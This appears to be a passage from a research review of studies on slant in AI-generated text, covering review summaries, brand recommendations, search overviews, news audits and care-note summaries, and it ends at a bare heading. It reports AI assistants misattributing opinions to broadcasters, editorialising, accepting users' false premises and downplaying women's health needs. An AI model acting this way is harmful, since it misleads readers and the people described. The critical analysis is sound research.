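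### Whether readers noticed, and how long it lasted

Shu and colleagues measured the summaries' influence but report no ratings of how neutral the texts seemed. Some readers may have found the default version slanted and changed their views anyway, perhaps because they agreed with the slant. Half the participants learned beforehand whether an AI or a human had written their text. Karell and colleagues found that knowing this did not significantly affect how much readers of the AI versions remembered, but the main opinion results combine participants who knew with those who did not.

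Ratings of neutrality would also help to explain why the conservative version influenced mainly conservatives. Liberals may have recognised the slant and resisted it, as theories of motivated reasoning predict. But conservatives did not resist the liberal version, so this explanation requires that they were less watchful than liberals or that the liberal slant was harder to spot. Another possibility is that the model wrote the conservative text clumsily, so readers of all kinds noticed something was wrong and only those who already agreed accepted it.

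Participants answered right after reading, so the experiment does not show whether the effect lasted until the next day. Karell suggests that small effects could compound for people who use chatbots often, though he told Dolan that this needs further research. For that to happen, the chatbot's answers would have to keep leaning the same way, and each effect would have to last long enough for the next to add to it. A second summary with the same slant might also have less effect than the first, because the reader has already heard that side. Testing for compounding would require questioning the same people again after weeks of ordinary chatbot use.

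## Products, brands and news stories condensed by AI

Shu and colleagues had to judge GPT-4o's histories against Wikipedia, which has its own framing. When a model summarises a text it is given, researchers can instead compare the summary with that text, though this tests the summary's fidelity rather than its balance.

### Comparing a summary with its source

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classed every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. Their rate of "framing change" is the share of summaries whose class differs from their source's, which this report calls a change in sentiment.

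They also measured primacy bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first. They split each source into three equal parts and used a program to score how similar in meaning the summary was to each part. They counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the first part exceeded its similarity to the middle part by more than 0.05, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

One example is a customer's review of a Samsung tablet. The customer first praises the price, wallpaper and apps, then mentions the meagre 8 GB of storage, calls the tablet "very light and attractive", and finally says they are sending it back. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary covers the customisation and apps, the problems with storage, connection and battery, and the return. GPT-4o-mini classified the review as neutral and the summary as negative, so this counts as a framing change.

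The summary leaves out the praise for the tablet's price, speed and weight, and its sentiment class differs from the original's. But the customer's stance is the same in both. The customer wrote "I am disappointed" and returned the tablet, so many people would call the original negative too.

Suppose the same summary scored 0.86 for similarity to the first third of the review and 0.84 for the middle third. The gap is 0.02, so the summary passes the primacy test. If the middle score were 0.80, the gap would be 0.06 and the summary would fail. The test doesn't measure similarity to the last third, so a summary that never mentioned the return could still pass.

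A high primacy score is not always a fault, because the opening of an interview usually introduces the guest and the subject. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's peer reviewers that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The area chair who oversaw the reviews disagreed, saying that summarising would then have no purpose.

### Why the rates rose between versions

The final paper reports framing change in 26.42 percent of summaries and primacy bias in 10.12 percent. The first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gave 21.86 and 5.94 percent. It covered four models: GPT-3.5-turbo, two of Meta's Llama 3 models and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. After a reviewer asked about other models, the researchers added Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma-3-27B, which had higher rates:

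| Model | Framing change, reviews | Framing change, interviews | Primacy bias, reviews | Primacy bias, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the first four | 20.0% | 23.8% | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

Averaging all six models over both kinds of text gives exactly the final figures. The increase therefore comes from the choice of models, and choosing others would have changed the headline rate. The two added models, both from 2025, were the newest in the study, so the results give no reason to assume that newer models are more faithful. Both are well behind today's leading models.

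GPT-4o-mini's mistakes probably inflate the rates. When the researchers had it rate products from 500 reviews and grouped the ratings into three classes, it matched the customers' stars 92 percent of the time. If it made independent mistakes on 8 percent of sources and 8 percent of summaries, about 15 percent of faithful summaries would seem to change class. That is close to the 14.5 to 16 percent measured for GPT-3.5-turbo and the Llama models on reviews. The 15 percent estimate is probably too high, because a confusing review will often have a confusing summary, and some customers give stars that don't fit their words. The researchers report no similar check for the interviews.

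The product reviews were also longer than most customers write, which gave the models more to leave out. Alessa and colleagues told the peer reviewers that they had picked the 1,000 longest, averaging about 2,200 tokens, or perhaps 1,600 words. The first version of the paper, however, describes a random sample.

### The purchase experiment

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. After reading a summary, they said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent after reading the original review, and were willing to pay 4.5 percent more. The researchers added the experiment because a peer reviewer complained that they had assumed, without testing, that altered summaries influence people.

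The difference is 32 percentage points, although it appears as "32% more likely" in both the paper's abstract and the university's article. In relative terms, people were about 60 percent more likely to say yes, since 84 is about 1.6 times 52.

The result does not apply to AI summaries in general, because the researchers chose examples with extreme framing changes. In every case the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. Participants were comparing a lukewarm or bad report of a product with a good one, so their preference for the good one is unsurprising. Turning a complaint into a recommendation is also closer to a plain error than to subtle framing. A third group that read faithful summaries would have shown whether a short, tidy text in itself makes a product more attractive.

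This choice of examples also explains an apparent contradiction with the same paper's finding that models tended to play down praise in product reviews. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which happened in 6 to 7 percent of review summaries by GPT-3.5-turbo and the Llama models and 21 percent of those by Phi-3-mini. Changes from neutral or negative to positive, the only kind used in the purchase experiment, happened in about 4 percent of summaries by each of these four models. If most of the original reviews were positive, that alone would make downward changes more common, because a positive review cannot become more positive in this classification.

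If the purchase effect is accurate and 4 percent of summaries have it, it would raise people's willingness to buy by little more than one percentage point across all summaries. Summaries that tone down praise might offset or outweigh this increase, but the experiment did not include any.

The sample of 70 people is small, and the significance test treats it as larger than it was. The researchers report a chi-squared statistic of 78. When a test compares two yes-or-no rates, this statistic cannot exceed the number of observations, so they must have counted several decisions from each person. The percentages imply about 700 decisions, or ten per person. The test assumes these decisions are independent, but someone who says yes to a headset may tend to say yes to most things. A gap of 32 points would probably still be significant in an analysis that accounted for this, though its exact size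 is uncertain.

The study also did not compare the models with human summarisers, who alter their sources too. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reported that AI "hallucinated 60% of the time when queried about the products", but that figure came from a separate test in which models had to say whether political news items were true.

### Fixes that made something else worse

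Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of reducing these problems, including some aimed at false answers about news. The simplest was to tell the model to be an unbiased summariser that preserves the original sentiment. On product reviews, this instruction reduced framing change in Phi-3-mini from 34.5 to 25.5 percent but raised it in the smaller Llama model from 14.9 to 24.0 percent. In the larger Llama model, framing change barely moved, but primacy bias rose from 7.0 to 22.9 percent.

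For the larger Llama model on reviews, making negative words less likely as the model wrote reduced framing change more than any other method. The rate of framing change fell from 14.5 to 13.6 percent, a difference of nine summaries in a thousand that could easily be chance, while primacy bias rose to 18.4 percent. Suppressing negative words could also make summaries of complaints less faithful, by producing the same error that made people in the purchase experiment more willing to buy.

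Another method summarised the beginning, middle and end of the review separately, giving each an equal share of the length. The summaries became more similar to all three parts, but primacy bias rose to 15.1 percent, from 7.0 percent with no fix. Shuffling the sentences before the model read them also raised it, to 11.5 percent. If the researchers scored those summaries against the original order, the position of the sentences cannot explain the result. The openings of reviews may contain more of what a summary needs.

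### Summaries on hotel and car sites

Shopping and travel sites usually condense many reviews into one summary. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews from the preceding year. VADER, a program that scores the emotional tone of text from −1 to +1, gave the summaries an average of 0.94 and the reviews 0.71, a very large difference (d = 1.30). The gap was widest for hotels with low ratings and few reviews, where guests most need accurate information.

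Part of the gap may come from comparing one score with an average of many. Suppose 85 of a hotel's 100 guests write reviews that score 0.95 and 15 write angry ones that score −0.65. The average is 0.71. A summary that reports mostly praise and then mentions the complaints could easily score 0.94, even though it reflects the balance of opinion fairly well. When a hotel's reviews are already very positive, its summary has little room to score higher, which may help explain why the gap was smaller for such hotels. In *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, Holtz (2026) asks whether the result would hold with other measures of sentiment and objects to drawing general conclusions about AI from one site.

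These summaries were more positive than their sources, while Alessa and colleagues found that models muted praise. These results don't conflict, because the measures are too different. Scores of 0.71 and 0.94 would probably both count as positive in a three-class scheme, so the shift on TripAdvisor would not register as a framing change.

*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a nine-month field experiment that randomly assigned 152,634 users of a car-selling platform in Asia to different versions of the site. Some users saw a review summary that listed a car's strengths and weaknesses, while others saw only the strengths. When the summaries had no authorship label, users who saw only strengths requested a dealer appointment for 2.7 percent of the cars they viewed, compared with 2.5 percent for users who saw both. The difference in purchases was not statistically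 significant.

An increase of 0.2 points is small for a change as drastic as leaving out every weakness, and far below the 32 points in the purchase experiment. But the cars cost about $62,000 on average and their buyers had many other sources of information, whereas saying yes to an imaginary headset costs nothing. Users bought only about 550 cars across all versions of the site, so the car experiment could also have missed a modest effect on sales.

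### Which brands a model recommends

A shopper who asks a model for a recommendation has no source text to check it against, and the framing begins with which brands the model mentions. In *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024) asked four models to complete sentences, such as one describing shoes from "Nike (a global brand)" as fashionable, unfashionable or alright. All four tended to link global brands with favourable words and local brands with unfavourable ones. The pattern mostly held when the sentences said only "global brand" or "local brand", so it does not depend on the models having read more about Nike than about a small Nigerian shoemaker.

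The preference often reversed when the request included a buyer. When the prompt described someone from a particular country who wanted to choose between a global and a local brand at the same price, GPT-4o picked the local one 75 percent of the time. Two of the other models did so more often, while Google's Gemma usually chose the global brand. GPT-4o picked the local brand 99 percent of the time for shoes but less than 2 percent of the time for electronics.

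In a third test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to recommend gifts for two friends, one in a rich country and one in a poor country. It recommended the luxury brand for 99 percent of the friends in rich countries and 2 percent of those in poor countries, although the prompt allowed the same brand for both. Mentioning both countries in one request may have suggested that the country should affect the answer. Asking about each friend separately would have been a fairer test of the model's assumptions about people in poor countries.

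More recent work suggests that fame matters most when a model has little other information. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one of ten skincare products, nine of them from invented brands. When prices, ratings and descriptions were identical, the models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials. This preference has some basis, since a known brand exists and has customers. In head-to-head comparisons, an invented brand won half the time when its rating was about 0.075 stars higher. The models differed a good deal, and Claude Sonnet was the hardest to move away from the familiar brand.

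In an experiment by Chu and Hou, AI models recommended an invented brand over a real one 73 percent of the time when its advertising copy cited a made-up clinical trial and everything else was equal. Chu and Hou equate this effect to 0.17 extra stars in the brand's rating. The rate was 55 percent for Claude Sonnet and 99 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Sales pressure such as "limited stock" had a much smaller effect. The models could not check the trial, but a shopper who reads only the recommendation would not know that it rested on the seller's own claim. When all nine invented brands made similar claims, the models recommended the real brand 94 percent of the time.

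*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found that six models often left out large, established brands when the request named only a type of product, which complicates the idea that models favour whatever is popular. For cordless drills and hiking jackets, the models tended to recommend expensive brands, though this did not hold for every category. Adding the shopper's needs and budget to the request could bring the missing brands back, so the models had information about them even when they left them out.

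The brands that models prefer also depend on how the question is asked. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), models tended to name market leaders such as Google and Walmart at first, but often preferred smaller brands such as DuckDuckGo and Aldi when they then chose from a list. The study also tested whether models favour their own makers. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92 percent of answers, compared with 15 percent for other companies' models. However, Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did, so models do not always favour their makers' products.

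A model's country of origin may have a similar influence. *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Chinese and international models on 1,909 English-language questions. Chinese brands appeared in 97 percent of the Chinese models' answers and 31 percent of the international models'. The Chinese models also mentioned Western brands more often, but only by 9 percentage points, so a general tendency to name more brands explains little of the difference. Someone who uses only one model would have no reason to suspect that another would list different brands.

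### Framing in one-sentence news summaries

Sentiment scores miss much of the framing in news, so in *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi looked for framing directly. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the story through a recognisable interpretation, whether by emphasis, omission, evaluative wording or attributing responsibility. Twenty-seven systems produced 15,499 summaries of BBC articles, and three OpenAI models labelled each summary by majority vote. A linguistics expert labelled 320 of them independently of the models and consulted a second expert about doubtful cases.

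Larger systems such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often framed a higher share of their summaries than the BBC's own writers did. Nearly all of them exceeded the human rate in political news, and many did so in health and science, where human writers framed their summaries least often and readers might expect the plainest reporting. Smaller systems often fell below the human rates, but Pastorino and Moosavi attribute much of this to poor writing, because a garbled sentence can hardly convey an interpretation.

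Length may explain some of the difference. Framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, and a longer text has more room for a loaded word or an explanation of who is to blame. The correlation with length was weak (0.19), so length probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Comparing human and AI summaries of equal length would show how much length contributes.

The jury and the expert labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. Kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

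κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The error rates in the paper imply that the jury matched the expert label on about 81 percent of summaries. With chance agreement of about 50 percent, κ = (0.81 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.62, which fits the reported figure. Researchers conventionally call this substantial agreement, but the jury still disagreed with the experts on roughly one summary in five, so its verdict on any single summary is not very reliable.

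This figure does not measure how well experts agree with each other, because the second expert helped only with doubtful cases and did not label every summary independently. If two experts working independently would also differ on a fifth of the summaries, the jury is about as good as a person, and the difficulty lies in the concept of framing. The jury is a poor substitute if the experts would differ on only a twentieth.

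Pastorino and Moosavi correct for the jury's mistakes when they calculate each system's rate. Experts saw framing in 77.8 percent of the summaries that the jury called framed and 16.3 percent of those that it called unframed, so each summary counts as 0.778 or 0.163 instead of 1 or 0. If the jury called 40 percent of a system's summaries framed, the corrected rate would be

0.40 × 0.778 + 0.60 × 0.163 = 0.41

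This works well for averages if the jury makes the same kinds of mistake everywhere. But the 320 expert labels are all for AI summaries, so they cannot show whether the jury judges human writing the same way. If the jury detects framing more readily in a language model's style of writing, the gap between models and BBC writers will look wider than it is. A few hundred expert labels on the BBC's own summaries would test this.

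## AI summaries at the top of search results

In most of the tests so far, a model condensed a text that somebody had chosen. A search engine's AI summary draws on several web pages that the company's software selects, so it can favour one side through its sources as well as its wording. The best-known example is Google's AI Overviews, which appears above the ordinary results and, by Google's count, reaches more than 2 billion people. *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (Voitl and Roth, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center report in which about 60 percent of Americans said they read such summaries and 10 percent weren't sure.

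### From many pages to one answer

Google's software first determines whether to show a summary. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7 percent of them. The rate was 64.7 percent for searches phrased as questions and much lower for politically sensitive subjects. Google says it withholds overviews on sensitive or fast-changing topics but does not publish its criteria. Deciding which subjects are too sensitive is a value judgment, though its only effect is that people see the usual list of links.

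In the next step, retrieval, the software searches for pages that might answer the question, so that the model can write from them instead of relying only on its training. The user's wording affects which pages turn up, since a search for the dangers of raw milk will find different articles from a search for its benefits. Publishers' restrictions can also affect the results. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots about BBC News stories published that day. Grok 4 cited the BBC for 28.5 percent of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. The researchers suspect that the difference partly reflects which companies obey the BBC's limits on automated copying. If so, a legal dispute can affect whose account of an event a reader gets.

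The software then selects from the pages it has found. Google describes the sources of its overviews as top web results, but 29.8 percent of the sites they cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that the cited sites were more credible on average than those on the first page. Their higher credibility is reassuring about accuracy, but credible sites can share an outlook.

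A long list of references does not guarantee variety either. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) measured how unevenly Chinese-language overviews distribute their references among sites. It used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every site gets the same number of references and approaches 1 if a few sites get nearly all of them. The coefficient was 0.895 for the Chinese search engine Baidu and 0.500 for Google. Baidu's most cited site supplied 27.1 percent of its references, while Google's supplied 6.6 percent.

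Finally, the model merges the pages into one text. Suppose somebody looks up why Harwick's Mill Lane pool is closing, and the software picks the council's announcement, a newspaper report, the residents' petition and a blog in which an engineer argues that a cheap repair would save the roof. An ordinary results page would list these as four links from named sources, and their titles would probably show that they disagree. The AI summary might read: "The Mill Lane pool is closing because it needs a new roof and costs £400,000 a year. Some residents oppose the closure."

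The summary presents the council's justification as the plain explanation, gives the residents' opinion but not their reasons, and leaves out the engineer. A link after the first sentence may lead to the council's announcement, but readers can't tell from the sentence itself that it came from one party to the dispute.

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care and compared the overviews with featured snippets, which are short answers that Google takes from a web page. When both appeared on the same results page, they were inconsistent in 33 percent of cases. Some of these conflicts may come from mistakes instead of real disagreement between sources, but in either case a parent who read only the overview would not know about the conflict.

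Google argues that overviews are reliable because the model has to work from the pages it retrieves. To test this, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery split overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages cited for it. The pages conflicted with 4.1 percent of the claims and did not address another 7.0 percent, though some of the missing support may have been in text the researchers' software failed to collect. This kind of check compares each claim with its sources individually. Both sentences about Mill Lane would pass because each has a source, and so would a summary that took every claim from the same side of a debate.

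### Summaries that took one side

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such one-sided summaries in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. (This Xu is not the one who studied Google.) They showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. A control group of 396 saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page, that stressed either benefits or harms. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the same results and was instructed to highlight one side.

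Participants then used six-point scales to report their attitude to the product or practice, their intentions (such as how likely they were to drink raw milk) and their view of a related policy.

| Page | Attitude | Intention | Policy view |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 3.43 | 3.45 | 2.18 |
| Benefits, middle of page | 3.74 | 3.53 | 2.26 |
| Benefits, top of page | 3.89 | 3.65 | 2.23 |
| Harms, middle of page | 3.17 | 3.19 | 1.89 |
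| Harms, top of page | 2.92 | 3.01 | 1.79 |

With the two positions combined, benefit summaries made attitudes more favourable than in the control group (d = 0.25) and harm summaries made them less favourable (d = −0.27). These effects are about as large as that of GPT-4o's deliberately liberal histories on political opinions. Harm summaries also lowered intentions (d = −0.21) and changed policy views (d = −0.23), while benefit summaries had no significant effect on either.

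The data do not establish that warnings persuade people more than praise does. In a direct comparison, the two kinds of summary did not differ significantly in their effect on intentions (p = 0.27) or policy views (p = 0.10). The experiment may have been too small to detect a weaker effect of the benefit summaries.

The researchers probably reversed the policy scores without mentioning it. The paper describes statements in favour of restrictions, such as limits on selling raw milk, and a scale on which higher numbers mean more support. Taken literally, the scores would mean that reading about harms made people less willing to restrict the product. The control group's average of 2.18 would also mean that people with lukewarm attitudes to these products firmly opposed restricting them.

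### Placement, familiarity and trust

Xu and colleagues expected summaries at the top to have more influence because of anchoring, people's tendency to rely on whatever they read first. Position affected attitudes but not intentions or policy views, and the difference in attitudes between top and middle was significant only for harm summaries (d = −0.17).

Anchoring can't explain most of the effect, because summaries in the middle of the page also changed attitudes. Benefit summaries raised the average attitude score by 0.46 points at the top and 0.31 in the middle, and harm summaries lowered it by 0.51 and 0.26, respectively. Moving AI summaries further down the page might therefore weaken their influence without removing it.

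Benefit summaries had more effect on the attitudes and intentions of people who said they knew little about the topic. This fits Karell's suspicion that the history summaries worked because few readers knew the events. Harm summaries showed no reliable pattern like this, perhaps because even people who know something about raw milk pay attention to a warning about kidney failure. The researchers asked about familiarity after participants saw the page, so reading it may have made some people feel better informed.

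Trust in AI mattered more consistently. Among people who trusted AI more, benefit summaries had a larger effect on attitudes and intentions, and harm summaries had a larger effect on intentions and policy views. But trust can't be randomly assigned, and people who trust AI may be easier to persuade in general. In the experiment on sycophantic advice, labeling a reply as AI-generated lowered people's trust in the reply but not its influence on them. The results are compatible if people's general trust in AI predicts how much a text influences them, but a label on the text doesn't change that influence.

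About 19 percent of participants answered incorrectly when asked whether their page had contained an AI summary, but excluding them did not change the main results. Xu and colleagues also asked those who had read a summary how useful and trustworthy it was. Readers found harm summaries more useful than benefit summaries but trusted both about equally.

The experiment shows that the summary influenced readers, but the researchers did not ask whether it seemed neutral or one-sided. Readers could have compared it with the results on the same page. Voitl and Roth describe a small study by the Center for News, Technology and Innovation in which many people worried about political bias in traditional news but considered chatbots neutral. People who expect chatbots to be neutral may not look for a slant in an AI summary.

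### Position, repetition and authorship

The researchers told GPT-4o to take one side, so the summaries provide no evidence about whether real search summaries favour one side. A third kind of summary, written by GPT-4o without that instruction, would have shown whether the model favoured a side by default and whether this affected readers.

The experiment also does not show that AI authorship contributed to the effect. No page had a human-written summary in the same position, or the same summary without the "AI Overview" heading, so an editor's paragraph headed "In brief" might have had the same effect.

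Repetition could also explain part of the effect. The control page made four points for each side, and a benefit summary repeated the points in favour. Xu and colleagues reply that the summaries contained no new information and that reading times did not differ significantly between the five groups. But the times they report average about 99 seconds for pages with a summary and 86 for pages without one, and directly comparing everyone who saw a summary with everyone who did not would probably have shown a significant difference. If people read the summary as well as the results, they read one side's case twice. Adding a few more ordinary results in favour of that side would show how large an effect repetition has on its own.

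The twelve results are also a questionable standard of neutrality. The page gives each side four results, but the evidence on raw milk or fluoridation may not be evenly divided. A summary that concentrated on the infections people can catch from raw milk would be more one-sided than the page, but it might leave readers better informed. Readers whose views shift towards the summary's have therefore not necessarily been misled, and an even-handed summary of the results might itself be misleading.

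The experiment may understate the influence of a one-sided summary, because participants had the opposing results in front of them and had been asked to look through the page. Real users often read less. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent. But people who search on their own initiative can click through to an article and usually care about the answer, which might make them harder to sway.

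### Audits of real answers about news

Audits can check whether real AI answers contain value judgments. One of the largest audits of answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

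| Significant problem | Share of answers | Lowest and highest share reported by a broadcaster |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 45% | 26% and 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% and 51% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 8% and 40% |
| Missing context | 14% | 4% and 24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% and 17% |
| Editorialising | 6% | 2% and 15% |

Editorialising here means adding words that imply a point of view and are not in the cited source. The journalists counted it only where readers might attribute those words to the broadcaster, and found 141 significant cases in 2,221 answers. When asked how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, ChatGPT called his methods "simplistic, even flawed" and credited the claim to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Copilot, by contrast, answered the same question by presenting the White House's explanation as fact, although the Canadian journalist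 who rated the answer noted that several economists had refuted that explanation.

When AI assistants merged sources, they often obscured who held an opinion. Copilot took a Czech politician's praise of NATO from an interview and presented it as a fact about the alliance. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, though SVT had only reported what critics said.

The 6 percent figure for editorialising underestimates how often framing occurred, because the journalists counted omissions under missing context. For example, one Copilot answer about Chinese exports cited an article based on a radio debate between two opposing views, but included only one of them. The definition also compares an answer with its source, so an assistant that accurately repeated a slanted article would not count as editorialising.

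The 45 percent figure, by contrast, exaggerates the problem if people take it as a measure of distortion, as Voitl and Roth do when they write that the assistants misrepresented news content 45 percent of the time. An accurate and fair answer with no link to a source also counted as having a significant problem, and 42 percent of Gemini's answers had no direct link. Among answers that cited a broadcaster's content, 15 percent had significant inaccuracies, which is a closer measure of misrepresentation.

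The test itself may also have caused some of the sourcing problems. The broadcasters began each question with a request to use their own material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. The EBU and BBC suggest that this request may be why Gemini so often credited a broadcaster without linking to it.

Another weakness of the ratings is that journalists were judging how AI companies' products used their own employers' work. The broadcasters are campaigning for more control over that use, so they have an interest in the outcome. The ratings may still be right, and the examples are often convincing. But the share of answers with significant editorialising ranged from 2 to 15 percent across broadcasters, and some of that variation is probably because some journalists were stricter than others. Dutch journalists, for instance, objected to ChatGPT's phrase "positive developments" in an answer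 about climate change. Having the same journalists rate unlabelled summaries by human reporters would show how much of the editorialising they found is peculiar to AI.

Suzgun and colleagues tested accuracy instead of framing, but their audit helps explain where sourcing goes wrong. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked each of six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about that day's news. Four of the chatbots answered more than 90 percent correctly, although scores averaged about 16 points lower in a smaller test without answer options. In 71.5 percent of the errors, the chatbot had found either nothing relevant or a page on the same subject with different details. When it found the right page, it usually answered correctly.

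Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79 percent, compared with at least 89 percent in the other languages. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. One question was about Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC's Hindi service put it at 7 percent, while English-language shipping reports put it at 10 to 12 percent. The researchers sent all their questions from American servers, which may have made English sources more likely to appear. Still, if a chatbot can use figures from English sources in a fluent Hindi answer without the reader noticing, it can presumably adopt those sources' emphasis unnoticed too.

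The chatbots also tended to accept the user's version of events. When Suzgun and colleagues added a small factual error to questions about American and Canadian news, the accuracy of the four models they tested fell from 88–96 percent to 19–70 percent. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time. The test used factual errors, so it does not show how chatbots respond to loaded words or contested judgments. It does suggest that retrieving sources may not be enough to correct a false premise in a question.

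Later evidence is more mixed than the broadcasters' headline finding. The EBU was still citing its October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), although the models had changed by then. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a newer test in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The test's criteria include separating fact from opinion and giving balanced information on democratically important questions. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. However, several chatbots gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differed between its four nations. This is another way merging sources can hide a difference readers need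 to know about.

These audits tested chatbots, and their results may not apply to the summaries people see in search. In a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

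## Care records of men and women summarised by AI

The search and shopping experiments tested how AI text influences its readers. When a social worker reads a summary of a care record, the person it describes has the most at stake but may never see it. The summary can make that person sound frail or capable, cooperative or difficult, without saying anything false. Researchers call unfair differences in how texts portray groups representational harm. If such differences affect who gets treatment or services, they call the result allocational harm.

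In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) looked for gender differences in AI summaries of real care notes from a London council. Summaries by Google's Gemma mentioned women's health problems less often and less directly than the same problems in men, while those by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference.

### The same record with the gender changed

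Rickman took notes about real people, changed only the person's gender, had language models summarise both versions and compared the results. The method rests on counterfactual fairness, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A model meets it if its output for a person would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Language models vary their wording at random, so the standard concerns probabilities:

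P(summary | record, gender set to female) = P(summary | record, gender set to male)

Names and pronouns will differ, but otherwise any given summary should be equally likely for both.

Social workers wrote the notes between 2010 and 2020, and each note briefly described an older person's care needs. Rickman excluded notes that mentioned domestic violence or conditions such as a past mastectomy, because changing the person's gender would also have changed the situation. Rickman also excluded notes of more than 500 words, which the available hardware could not process. Llama 3 corrected the typing errors in the rest and then rewrote each note for the other gender. After Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length, 617 pairs remained, 361 of them originally about women and 256 about men. The average age was 82.5.

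Four models summarised every version: Gemma and Llama 3, both from 2024, and two older models for comparison, Google's T5 and Meta's BART. Each produced summaries at six length limits, for a total of 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), the press release from Rickman's university, incorrectly gives the number of pairs as 29,616.

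### Blunter about men, vaguer about women

The BART and T5 summaries differed somewhat between men and women, but with no clear pattern. In one pair, BART added a sentence about "unwise decisions" to the woman's summary only. In another, it mentioned that a man with dementia had made friends and enjoyed singing, while the woman's version covered her need for support and the risk of her wandering. That pair emphasised the woman's needs more than the man's, whereas Gemma tended to emphasise the man's more.

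Gemma's summaries differed most. These are some of the words it used significantly more often for one gender:

| Word | Summaries of women | Summaries of men |
|---|---|---|
| disabled | 1 | 18 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| able | 689 | 848 |
| needs | 3,656 | 3,209 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Gemma's summaries more often described men as "disabled" or "unable" to do something, and women as having "needs" or managing "despite" their impairments. But "able" was also more common for men, so the summaries may have been blunter about both what men could do and what they couldn't.

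Some of these gaps are large in relative terms but involve few summaries. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, so "complex" appeared in at most 4.5 percent of the men's and 2.8 percent of the women's. Differences across whole topics were smaller, with summaries of men containing about 5 percent more terms for physical health, 8 percent more for mental health and 10 percent more for physical appearance than summaries of women.

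The word "text" is so common in the women's summaries because Gemma often began them with a phrase such as "The text describes", whereas it began the men's by describing the man. Some summaries were limited to 50 tokens, or perhaps 40 words, so an opening like that left less room for diagnoses. Gemma may therefore have left out some of the women's health problems because of this phrasing, but whatever the cause, a social worker reading the summaries would not learn about those problems. Rickman found no sign that gender differences in sentiment depended on the length limit, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but that test pooled all four models and did not cover health terms.

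Rickman also measured sentiment, after rejecting one scoring program that rated the original notes differently depending on gender. The two remaining programs hardly agreed (correlation 0.09), but both rated Gemma's summaries of men as more negative. In a care record, negative wording often describes a need, so a person who wants help may be better off with the more negative summary. The scores alone therefore don't show that Gemma was biased against men.

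### Chance differences between summaries

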